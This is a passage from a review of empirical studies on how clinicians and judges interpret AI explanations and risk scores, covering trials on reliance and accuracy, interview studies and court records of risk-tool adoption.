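| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Weight of advice is a measure of reliance:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

A sonographer who first estimates 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and settles on 213 has moved 65% of the way towards the model, which gives a weight of 0.65. Nicolson and colleagues judged whether reliance was appropriate by comparing the model's error with the error in the participant's first estimate.

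Of the changes between the last two columns, only the small rise in confidence was statistically significant. It may have come from practice, since everyone saw the explanations last, on their third attempt at the task. Error fell on average, but results varied widely, with six participants improving by up to 7.1 days and four getting worse by up to 4.6. The ten individual changes give a 95% confidence interval for the average that runs from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the explanations could still have a worthwhile benefit that ten people were too few to detect.

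The participants' comments suggest why they responded so differently. One wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". That person's agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. Another complained that the boxes often covered parts of the skull that nobody can analyse by eye, "but maybe the algorithm can". A third said they needed no explanation of an algorithm "proven to be accurate", a view close to Alex John London's.

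Nicolson and colleagues suspect that trust fell among participants whose own way of judging the images did not match the explanation. Comparing the two is reasonable if a good model has to reason like a sonographer. But this model's average error was 9.4 days on its own, so participants who ignored it because its explanation looked odd usually lost accuracy. Selbst and Barocas had warned that intuition can mislead people in this way.

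In general, agreement between the clinician's reasons and the model's may not matter much for trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared the features that clinicians and an AI system gave as reasons for the same diagnosis. Clinicians trusted the system more when the features overlapped more, but the correlation was only 0.087, so overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust.

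### Stated usefulness and measured influence

Hospitals often ask staff whether they find a tool useful, because this is much easier than measuring how it affects their decisions. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) compared the two measures in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They gave 86 intensive-care doctors written cases of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked for doses of fluid and vasopressor. Each doctor saw some cases with no help, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI suggestion, and some with an AI suggestion plus a list of the inputs that had influenced it most.

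The AI suggestion moved fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour from what doctors prescribed without help, and by 85 ml per hour when it came with an explanation. Vasopressor doses moved by the same amount with or without the explanation. On average, the doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained suggestions. In the eye-tracking study, too, usefulness ratings were unrelated to how often doctors looked at an explanation.

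Nagendran and colleagues conclude that such ratings are a questionable way to evaluate explanations. The ratings certainly predict poorly whether explanations change prescriptions. But a doctor may find an explanation useful because it persuades her to ignore a bad suggestion, which would move her dose further from the AI's. Nobody knows the right doses for these patients, so the study can't show whether the doctors who valued the explanations used them well.

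Nicolson and colleagues knew the true gestational ages, so they could check whether participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve when they had them (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error). This result comes from ten people who gave their ratings after they had finished, but it is a reason not to dismiss ratings altogether.

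Trust can also fall while accuracy rises. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians' trust ratings averaged 4.62 for a system that listed each feature's contribution and 4.95 for the Centor score, a simple checklist doctors already use.

### Explanations made faulty on purpose

Replacing an explanation with nonsense while leaving the advice unchanged can show whether doctors take in the explanation's content. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, did this with a system that recommends insulin doses.

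Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases under three conditions, at least a week apart. Compared with doses set by three specialists, their average error was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the AI's suggested dose and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. The drop from 1.01 to 0.89 when the explanation was added was not statistically significant. Confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 without help to 7.79 with the dose and 8.49 with the dose and explanation. Only the four junior clinicians were significantly more accurate with the dose and explanation than without help.

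The researchers then shuffled the explanations for ten cases, without telling the clinicians, so that each contribution was attached to the wrong input. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense by accident. The benefit of the explained advice shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the junior clinicians.

The content of these explanations seems to have made a difference, unlike that of the maps in Jabbour's trial. It is less clear that the faulty explanations did harm, because He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence. A doctor who kept the same dose but felt less sure of it after seeing a nonsensical explanation would lower the score, even though losing confidence is a sensible response.

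The genuine explanations have a problem of their own. The original attributions often contradicted medical knowledge, so a panel of specialists helped the engineers write rules for them. The program then looked for the attributions that minimised:

mismatch with the model's outputs + Σ λₖ × (violation of medical rule k)

The first term rewards faithfulness. The second pulls the attributions toward what a doctor would expect, and each λ sets how strongly. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3, and their blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. According to the original explanation, this combination had pushed the recommended dose down, which makes no medical sense. In the corrected explanation, it had pushed the dose up, although the dosing model had not changed.

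Specialists judged 74.3% of the items in the final, corrected explanations to be fully correct, up from 52.5%, but they checked the items against medical guidance, not against the model's computation. If the model really had lowered the dose for a medically wrong reason, the corrected explanation would hide a fault that the original had revealed. Correcting an explanation this way makes it look more like a justification of the decision, but may make it a less accurate description of how the model reached it.

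### Sources that seem to support an answer

A citation to a medical textbook is supposed to justify an answer. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answer. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer.

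Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. How the physicians responded to CORA depended heavily on what they thought of its sources:

| Situation | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

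It was reasonable for the physicians to give weight to the sources, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supportive source and on 65.8% of the others. The physicians also read the sources as intended, as reasons to believe the answer. Relying on the sources became a problem when one seemed to support a wrong answer.

The study does not establish that the citations caused this. Every physician saw them, so there was no comparison group that saw only CORA's answer. A physician already persuaded by the answer may also have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to rate them separately. The second row of the table is based on only 48 decisions.

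### What 51 imaging studies add up to

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies whose evaluators they counted as clinicians. Explanations had a positive effect on understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, on trust in 24 of 33, and on diagnostic decisions in 23 of 34. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by checking whether clinicians accepted wrong predictions. Two of those found a benefit and two found harm.

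The figure for diagnostic decisions is also too favourable to explanations. One of the review's examples of a positive effect is a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when saliency maps were added. Nearly all the gain came from the predictions, and the maps' contribution was not statistically significant. Of the decisions neurosurgeons changed because of the maps, 31% were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect.

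Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies they reviewed at low risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 31 at high risk. These ratings add up to 52, one more than the number of studies. They automatically rated a study as high risk if it had fewer than ten evaluators, and the median number of evaluators was ten. The largest study in the review, which they rated as low risk, had 118 participants who were not medical experts. The 51 studies had 861 participants in total and do not include Jabbour's trial, which had 457.

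A trial with only eight or ten clinicians is likely to miss a modest benefit, and one or two unusual participants can produce an apparent effect. Having each clinician review more cases helps little when clinicians respond as differently as the sonographers did.

Most of these trials also used written cases or stored images. A doctor at a bedside, by contrast, can examine the patient again, order another test or wait an hour to see whether a drug is working. In a trial, the AI may be wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Half of the AI cases in Jabbour's trial came from biased models, which should have made clinicians more suspicious than they would be of a tool that is nearly always right. But nobody gets hurt in a written case, so participants may check less carefully than they would at work.

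Only four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real patient care. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw a model's predictions and heatmaps while reading chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic, and did not change their diagnoses. In another, on narrowed neck arteries, diagnosis improved at three hospitals.

### Trials in which explanations helped

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports the clearest benefit. In its experiment, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with either explained or unexplained AI. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on diseased and healthy images, was 83.8% with explained AI and 79.1% with unexplained AI (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1.1 to 8.3 points). Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased images, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The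 averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy images with explained AI and 68% with unexplained AI. False alarms were also the main mistake that the biased models caused in Jabbour's trial.

Less specialised doctors may gain more from explanations, but they are often the least able to tell when an explanation is wrong. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations improved the accuracy of physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays, but did not significantly improve that of specialists. The insulin study found a similar pattern, but faulty explanations also harmed junior clinicians' decisions the most.

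The kind of explanation matters too. Ud Din and colleagues describe two small studies by Federico Cabitza and colleagues that used other explanations instead of the usual heatmaps. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and made their trust better match the system's reliability. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The first result agrees with Palod and colleagues' finding that people accepted fewer wrong exam answers when they saw arguments on both sides.

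Some reported benefits are hard to attribute to the explanation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control lung cancer, and their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% when they received a model's predictions with SHAP values. They never saw the predictions without the SHAP values, so the predictions alone might have raised accuracy just as much.

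*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance. The study counted both agreement with correct advice and rejection of incorrect advice as successes. If most of the advice is correct, overall performance can rise simply because clinicians accept more of it. Separate rates for correct and incorrect advice, like those Chanda and colleagues reported, would show whether this happened.

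### Confidence that a decision can be defended

The trials came closest to this outcome with ratings of confidence, usefulness and support:

| Task | Accuracy | Reliance | Nearest measure of whether the decision could be defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of respiratory failure | Yes | Only through accuracy | None |
| Gestational age | Yes | Yes | Confidence in the estimate |
| Doses for sepsis (2023) | No, since the right dose was unknown | Yes | Usefulness of the explanation |
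| Insulin doses | Yes | Only through accuracy | Confidence in the dose |
| Dermatology questions | Yes | Yes | Whether the sources supported the AI's answer |

Being confident in an answer is different from being able to defend it. A sonographer may feel sure that a fetus is 30 weeks old but only be able to tell a colleague that it looks that way. A doctor who is unsure of an insulin dose may still be able to defend it because it follows the guidelines and the patient's last three readings. In the insulin study, explanations raised confidence by 0.7 points on a ten-point scale without a significant gain in accuracy over the AI's dose alone. The clinicians may have felt that they now had reasons for the dose, or they may only have felt reassured, and a single confidence rating can't distinguish the two.

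Few studies collect enough information to investigate this. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together. A trial could go further by asking clinicians to write down, after each decision, the reasons they would give if a colleague questioned it. Specialists who had not seen the AI's output could then judge whether those reasons supported the decision. If a doctor wrote "the heatmap was over the left lung" as a reason for diagnosing pneumonia, that would be direct evidence of a normative reading.

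## Interviews and think-aloud sessions with judges and clinicians

To learn what professionals take an explanation to mean, researchers show them one and interview them about it, or run think-aloud sessions, in which people say what they are thinking as they work. A trial can show that a doctor changed a dose after seeing an explanation, but not how the doctor understood it. Participants in the interviews and think-aloud sessions searched the explanation for the kind of reason their job requires, and some inferred reasons that it did not contain. Few treated it as proof that the model's recommendation was right.

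### Hypothetical defendants

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues asked eight sitting US state judges to think aloud while deciding whether to release defendants before trial. All eight worked in districts that use a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment and had spent between 3 and 26.5 years on the bench.

The tool takes nine facts about a defendant, such as age, past convictions and missed court dates, and gives each a whole-number weight. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a warning flag for violence. A second step converts these into recommended conditions of release, which the judge is free to reject. Local courts, prosecutors and public defenders agree on the scheme for this conversion. In the study, the recommendations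 ran from A (release without conditions) to F (no release).

The researchers adapted real cases from a county in Iowa and invented the names and personal details. For each defendant, the judges first made a decision from the record and the tool's recommendation. They then saw counterfactuals and could change their minds. To find these, the researchers had gone through every combination of the nine facts and kept those that differed from the defendant's record in one respect and led to a different recommendation. One man's recommendation was D, release with a face-to-face meeting every two weeks. His counterfactuals were:

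| Single change to the record | New recommendation |
|---|---|
| One recent missed hearing instead of two or more | B: one phone call a month |
| No earlier sentence of incarceration | C: one meeting a month |
| Aged 21 or 22 instead of 23 or older | E: electronic monitoring or home detention |
| Another charge already pending | F: no release |

One red box on the screen showed the changes that led to milder recommendations, and another showed those that led to stricter ones. A judge could use them to see how much the recommendation depended on a single fact. A judge might give the recommendation less weight after noticing that this man would have been put under electronic monitoring if he were a year or two younger.

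All the judges passed a short comprehension test on the boxes, though half needed a second attempt at one question. But when they turned to the cases, they took the hypothetical changes in the boxes as facts about the defendant. One judge said of a man who had missed two hearings, "I see that he's only got one failure to appear". Read this way, the two boxes contradicted each other, because one described a better record and the other a worse one. Another judge asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" Several wanted to know what the pending charge was for, although the defendant had no pending charge and the tool would have treated any charge alike.

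The researchers then explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, and the judges disregarded the counterfactuals. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" Another was only "more firmly convinced I was right".

The researchers gave the first four judges no advice on how to use the counterfactuals, to avoid influencing them. For the other four, they added a live presentation with examples. For instance, a judge who thought a defendant had a good excuse for missing a hearing could look up what the tool would recommend with one fewer missed hearing. These judges could explain the counterfactuals back to the researchers, but once they had a case in front of them, they behaved as the first four had.

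One judge was a partial exception, saying that if a single small change to a case changed the recommendation a lot, "It would cause me to wonder what's going on with the PSA". The same judge could imagine using the counterfactuals to choose which facts about a defendant to ask about at a hearing, such as whether someone who missed court years ago had since been through treatment.

### Reasons a judge can use

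Yacoby and colleagues think the judges' legal training is a likelier cause of their confusion than a lack of statistical training. First-year law students learn to ask whether the plaintiff in a negligence case would still have been hurt if the defendant had taken more care. That counterfactual concerns something a person could have done differently. The counterfactuals on the screen were meant to show how the tool worked, and they changed a record that the defendant could no longer alter.

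This account fits what the judges said. A judge who detains someone needs reasons that concern that person, and the judges seem to have sorted the information on the screen by whether it could serve as one. A second conviction could be a reason for detention only if it was real, and information about the tool could not be a reason at all. The judges' mistake therefore differed from a normative reading, because they never concluded that the recommendation was right. They tried to use the explanation as a premise in their own justification, and dropped it when they found that it was not a fact about the defendant. The danger is that a judge might detain someone before finding this out. Detaining someone over a conviction that existed only in a counterfactual would probably violate the defendant's right to due process, as Yacoby and colleagues point out.

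Legal training cannot fully explain the judges' difficulty, because judges do sometimes reason in the way the counterfactuals required. Yacoby and colleagues mention discrimination cases, in which a court may ask whether a manager would have made the same decision if the employee's race had been different. That question changes a fact about the employee to test the manager, much as the counterfactuals changed a fact about the defendant to test the tool. But in a discrimination case the court has to judge the manager's decision, while in a bail hearing nobody has asked it to judge the tool. The judges' difficulty may come less from the form of the counterfactual than from the question they had to answer.

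We can't answer this question from the study, since all the participants were judges and saw the same layout. A clearer screen might have prevented the initial mistake. It would have been less likely to change what the judges did afterwards, because the second group understood the counterfactuals and still found no use for them.

Judges give a similar reason for rejecting tools that come with no explanation. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges about a sentencing tool the state introduced in 2020. The tool calculates a risk score from 0 to 18, but the judge sees only "Additional Information" if the score is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. About half the judges objected that such tools ignore the defendant's humanity, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot".

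Yet Pruss found that this was usually a secondary complaint. Most of the judges ignored the tool because they did not find it useful, and many did not know where to find it on the form. One phoned a supervisor during the interview to check that it existed. Pruss gives organisational reasons for the neglect: counties had settled habits about when to order a report on a defendant, the state had removed the tool's most controversial parts after public protest, and few judges had received proper training. Judges may sincerely believe in deciding on the individual and still ignore the tool for more mundane reasons. The review *Man and machine* (2026) concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions.

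### Counterfactuals as treatment

Heart specialists also misread counterfactuals, but in a different way. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 German cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist about a prototype that calculates risk from seven blood values and warns when a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. Participants saw three explanations of the same prediction: SHAP attributions, counterfactuals, and a rule stating which conditions were enough to produce the prediction. The interviewers asked whether each explanation was understandable, complete and trustworthy, and whether it gave guidance on how to act.

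Six of the 15 participants thought the counterfactuals could help them work out specific treatment steps. Some participants also read the separate scenarios as steps to follow in order. But an abnormal blood value can be a sign of heart failure without causing it, and correcting the value would then not help the patient.

The judges read a hypothetical change as a fact about the defendant, while these clinicians read one as something to treat. Each reading suits the reader's job, which supports the idea that professional habits shape how people interpret explanations. The comparison is loose, however, because the two groups saw different screens and Haas and colleagues had invited their participants to look for guidance on what to do.

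### Two explanations of one alert

Different explanation methods can give different accounts of the same prediction, even when they all work as intended, because each defines an input's contribution differently. Researchers call this the disagreement problem. The refused borrower's attributions similarly changed with the choice of reference applicant.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed such a disagreement to seven doctors and seven nurses who work in intensive care in Australia. None of them had used AI-driven decision support at work. The system in the study predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's condition will set off the hospital's early-warning alarm. Participants first answered questions about their experience and what would make them trust such a system, then looked at two patients for whom it had correctly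 predicted the alarm.

For each patient, they saw two lists of the three most important factors, each produced by a different method. For one patient, the top factor on one list was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while the other list left it out. For the other patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

The clinicians were not much troubled by this, as long as the alert was accurate. A senior doctor could think of many cases in which different evidence had led to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor, because staff would examine the patient anyway. Six of the 14 said more generally that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

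Data scientists seem more troubled by disagreement between explanations. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues interviewed some in 2022 and found that they often encountered it in their work. According to *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), the same research found that experts used arbitrary rules of thumb to choose between conflicting explanations. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) cites several user studies in which conflicting explanations confused people and lowered their trust in the system.

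The difference probably comes from what each group wants to know. A data scientist who wants to know what the model did can't get an answer from two conflicting lists. An intensive-care nurse wants to know what is wrong with the patient and can use both lists as suggestions of where to look. If the clinicians had treated the lists as the grounds for their decision, the conflict should have worried them more.

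The clinicians' tolerance of conflicting explanations depends on knowing that the alert was right. The interviews used alerts that had turned out to be right, but when an alert appears on a ward, nobody yet knows whether it is right, and a strange explanation might be one of the few warnings that it isn't. Rahman and colleagues did not test what clinicians would make of conflicting explanations for a false alarm.

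Decision subjects are in an even weaker position because they may see only one list. *Why do explanations fail?* warns that a dishonest developer could pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable.

### Learning something about the patient

Clinicians often used explanations as evidence about the patient, and in one Danish study this worked well. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj et al., 2025) reports interviews with five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for an online therapy service. The model uses questionnaire answers and background information to predict whether a person needs treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The psychologists read the records of four invented patients and made their own assessments, then looked at the model's prediction and at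 charts of the factors for and against it. The interviewers asked whether they could tell how certain the prediction was, whether the explanation was detailed enough, and whether they felt comfortable trusting the recommendation.

One of the invented patients was afraid of bridges and heights. His questionnaire totals, which the psychologists normally rely on, were all low, and they found him hard to assess. The model recommended treatment for a specific phobia, mainly because he had answered yes when asked if he had one. "Oh, didn't see that," said one psychologist. Another said they should have checked the relevant questionnaire.

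Here the explanation led the psychologists to a fact in the record that counted in favour of the treatment. They could check the answer themselves and judge its importance from their own training. The model happened to rely on a fact that a psychologist could also give as a reason, so an accurate description of the model supplied part of a justification.

*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and social workers. Participants thought aloud while using a mock-up that showed three hypothetical patients at low, medium and high risk of viral failure (when treatment stops controlling the virus). A separate view showed LIME's estimate, given as weights, of which factors had influenced the model. Interviewers then asked how useful and easy to use the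 mock-up was, how well it explained its results, and whether participants trusted it.

Some participants wanted to read the weights as shares of the patient's risk that they could address separately. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, "I'll fix that more than the other". Another imagined a patient with a 67% risk, of which 15 points came from homelessness, and said, "maybe I can have social work see if we can get them housing".

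These clinicians had sound reasons for wanting to find a homeless patient somewhere to live, because they had seen patients without an address struggle to receive their medicine. But a LIME weight doesn't show how much a patient's risk would fall if someone dealt with the problem. The mock-up also couldn't have given the clinicians what they were asking for, because the model had no data on housing. They were hoping for an account of what was wrong in the patient's life, with a percentage attached to each item.

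### Checking the model against oneself

Clinicians also used explanations to decide whether to take the model's output seriously, usually by checking whether it matched their own judgment. Twelve of the 14 participants in Rahman and colleagues' study linked trust to a match between the system and their own thinking. Ten of the 15 heart specialists said that the SHAP chart fitted their own assessment of the case.

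One of the Danish psychologists had come to trust the model more because it kept agreeing with them, but also saw the weakness in this test, adding, "But who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". The worry was reasonable because the developers had trained the model on treatment choices that psychologists at the same clinic had made. Agreement therefore shows that the model has learned the clinic's habits, but it is much weaker evidence that those habits are right.

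The psychologists did not accept every explanation that matched the data. When background characteristics appeared among the reasons for a prediction, they wanted to know why those characteristics should matter. One complained that the model "doesn't tell the story why the item is important", much as Swartout's medical students had asked why a dose was reduced. The psychologists also wanted more safeguards for decisions that could hurt someone. They were willing to let the model send clear cases on to an interview if it took suicide risk into account, but one thought it would be problematic to limit people's access to treatment based on automatic responses.

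Some clinicians would look at an explanation only if they disagreed with the model. A participant in the HIV study would click on it to see why the model rated a patient as high-risk when they would have said moderate, but otherwise might not bother. This saves time and focuses attention on cases where either the clinician or the model must be mistaken. But these clinicians would not see the model's reasons when they and the model are wrong in the same way.

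### Something to cite

A clinician or a judge can also cite an explanation to defend a decision, which is the use closest to a normative reading. The interviews contain surprisingly little of this. Wu and colleagues write that HIV clinicians must be able to justify AI decisions "to themselves and to patients", but that is their own interpretation, and none of the participants they quote makes the point. The clinician they quote on the need for a clearer calculation said it would probably increase her trust. Others wanted to show patients the charts to explain what happens to the virus when someone stops taking medicine, not to defend a recommendation.

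The best description of explanations being used to win arguments comes from a junior doctor in the Australian study, who expected such tools to become "bargaining chips" between members of a clinical team. The doctor thought colleagues would always trust data in black and white over somebody's gut feeling. If so, explanations would help justify decisions whether or not they contained good reasons. But only one of the 14 participants raised the point, and it was a prediction about how colleagues would behave.

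Clinicians asked directly about citing explanations were mostly unenthusiastic. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) asked medical experts whether they would use a similar explanation to explain a case to a colleague. Most gave low scores, although they had rated the explanations as moderately good or good in other respects. Haas and colleagues' interview guide included a question about justifying decisions to colleagues and patients. Of the 15 participants, four said the SHAP chart would be useful with patients and three said it would be useful with colleagues. Two had objections to each use.

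Users may find it easier to cite a tool's recommendation than its explanation. One judge in Yacoby and colleagues' study tended to follow the bail tool "for purposes of consistency" when its recommendation differed little from the judge's own view. Another left the training believing that judges were supposed to follow the tool. The trainers had told judges that they kept their discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. A judge could publicly give either consistency or an instruction to follow the tool as a reason without knowing how the tool works.

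Professionals may also use explanations to justify their decisions without admitting it to an interviewer. A doctor has little reason to volunteer that a model's explanation would help defend a decision that went wrong, and judges may play down the influence of a tool that threatens their independence.

### What clinicians ask for and what they do

These studies had between 5 and 16 participants each, so they can show that a certain reading occurs but not how common it is. None of the participants was making a decision about a real person. Most of the findings depend on what people said they thought or would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

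Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, compared a model's advice with and without explanations. Instead of interviews, they used an online questionnaire, completed by 23 health professionals who treat cancer patients with COVID-19. Participants decided whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients, with help from a model that scores each patient's severity from 0 to 3. For the first five, they saw only the score and the recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a chart of SHAP values and a plot comparing the patient with earlier ones. After each set, they answered the same questions about trust, satisfaction and understanding.

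Before they began, 21 of the 23 participants said that an explanation of each recommendation was important. But receiving explanations made no significant difference to their trust, satisfaction or understanding of how the model reached its recommendations. When the model agreed with their initial decision, five participants felt more reassured with explanations than without, and eight felt less reassured.

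The explanations may have affected how long people took to decide. Participants who agreed with the model took a median of 48 seconds per patient without an explanation and 38 seconds with one. Those who disagreed took 61 seconds without one and 84 seconds with one, though that difference was not statistically significant. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias, where people quickly accept an explanation that supports what they already think. But everyone saw the explained cases last, so participants may have become faster with practice, or bored.

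The fixed order also makes it hard to tell whether explanations helped people catch mistakes. The model wrongly recommended discharge for one patient in each set because it did not account for emergencies caused by cancer treatment. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the wrong recommendation given without an explanation, and 11 followed the one given with an explanation. The two patients had different complications, so the explanation may not have caused the improvement. Nearly all participants had asked for explanations, but nine spent less than six minutes on all ten patients, which left them little time to study the explanations.

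## Records of explanations and risk scores in use

The judges and clinicians in those interviews saw an explanation because a researcher showed them one. At work, many people who use a model see only its output. Most records from courts and public agencies therefore concern scores without explanations, and how people use a score is weak evidence of how they would read an explanation of it.

### Who gets to see explanations

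For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Some were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations had used them. Engineers were by far the most common readers of explanations, and mainly used them to check a model before release.

Bhatt and colleagues list eight example deployments. Five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None served the people the decisions were about. Wachter and colleagues had proposed counterfactual explanations for those people, but the only one on the list went to engineers. For the loan officers, analysts and moderators, the organisations judged explanations by whether the attributions added up correctly. The refused borrower's misleading attributions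 also passed that test.

Some companies wanted explanations for customers. One described having to "show your work" on underwriting decisions, as if explaining the model would give the reasons for a decision. But explanations often conflicted with what experts believed, sometimes because the model had learned an accidental pattern in the data. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, some explanations took too long to compute, and some could have exposed private data.

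Some organisations had experts check explanations before users saw them, and many considered a close match with expert intuition essential. An engineer can treat a mismatch as a clue to a fault. But if an organisation passes on only the explanations that experts find sensible, the model may look more reasonable to users than it is.

Newer surveys suggest that explanations have a wider readership but don't establish it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 people who had used explanation methods about a recent project. When describing their intended audience, 62% chose machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50% chose experts in other fields, and 29% chose non-experts (they could choose more than one). But 71% worked in universities, and an intended audience may never see the explanation. Twenty respondents wanted to increase trust, but only four had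 evaluated their explanations with a user study. Fifteen reported difficulty explaining results to end users.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms were already using AI. *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that 81% of the respondents using AI used an explanation method, most often feature importance or Shapley values. That figure counts firms that use a method, regardless of who reads the results.

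Lay readers may also struggle to understand explanations written for them. In the experiment reported in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers designed explanations for users such as nurses and patients. Most could produce technical explanations with standard software, but the intended readers would not have understood the results. Enforcing a policy on explanations improved compliance somewhat but did little to improve their quality. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025) notes that little research yet exists on how end users receive the explanations built into real systems.

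### A county that introduced risk scores overnight

Courts record their decisions in detail, so researchers can measure what happens when judges start to receive risk scores. On 14 January 2013, Travis County, Texas, went from scoring no defendants to scoring more than three-quarters of the people it booked into jail.

A pretrial officer interviews the defendant and adds up points for six facts: age at arrest, missed court dates, previous jail time, employment, housing stability and drug abuse. The total places the defendant in a low, moderate or high risk group. The officer often also recommends release or detention, and a recommendation for release goes to a judge.

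Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants booked just before the change with those booked just after it, who should otherwise have been alike. In simplified form, the calculation is:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × after + f(days from the change) + controls

The outcome might be 1 for someone released without having to post money and 0 for everyone else. "After" is 1 for people booked on or after 14 January and 0 for people booked earlier. The function f accounts for any gradual trend on either side of that date, so β₁ measures the sudden jump.

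Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5% and detention before trial fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted beyond two months. In an earlier version with the same title, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018) estimated the rise at 4.5 to 7.5% and the fall at 7 to 10%, mostly among poor defendants. These estimates include defendants who never received a score. If the policy affected only those who did, its effect on them was up to a third larger.

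The new procedure therefore changed what happened to defendants, at least for a while, but it is less clear how judges interpreted the scores. They may have learned something about each defendant, or felt safer releasing people when an officer's recommendation supported it. New defendants kept arriving with scores after the two months, so the fading effect is somewhat at odds with the idea that judges were simply responding to the information. The study compares scores with no scores, so it can't show what explanations would have added.

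### Small averages and large differences between judges

*Man and machine* reports modest effects in other courts. The strongest evidence for them is the first randomised trial of a risk-score tool in a real court, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who received the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates about who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those in the control group. The 70% overstates the tool's influence, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without it.

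Jodi Viljoen and colleagues' meta-analysis of 22 observational studies is more favourable to the tools. It found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration, which would reduce an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that higher risk scores led judges to give longer sentences and lower scores led them to give shorter ones. An average across all defendants could hide both effects. According to *Man and machine*, the influence of the recommendations declined over time in Stevenson and Doleac's data.

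Averages can also hide differences between judges. The American Constitution Society (2018) published a study of two states that had introduced tools to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates, but judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools' recommendations. Some judges may not have looked at the recommendations, like those Pruss met in Pennsylvania who did not know where to find the tool on the form.

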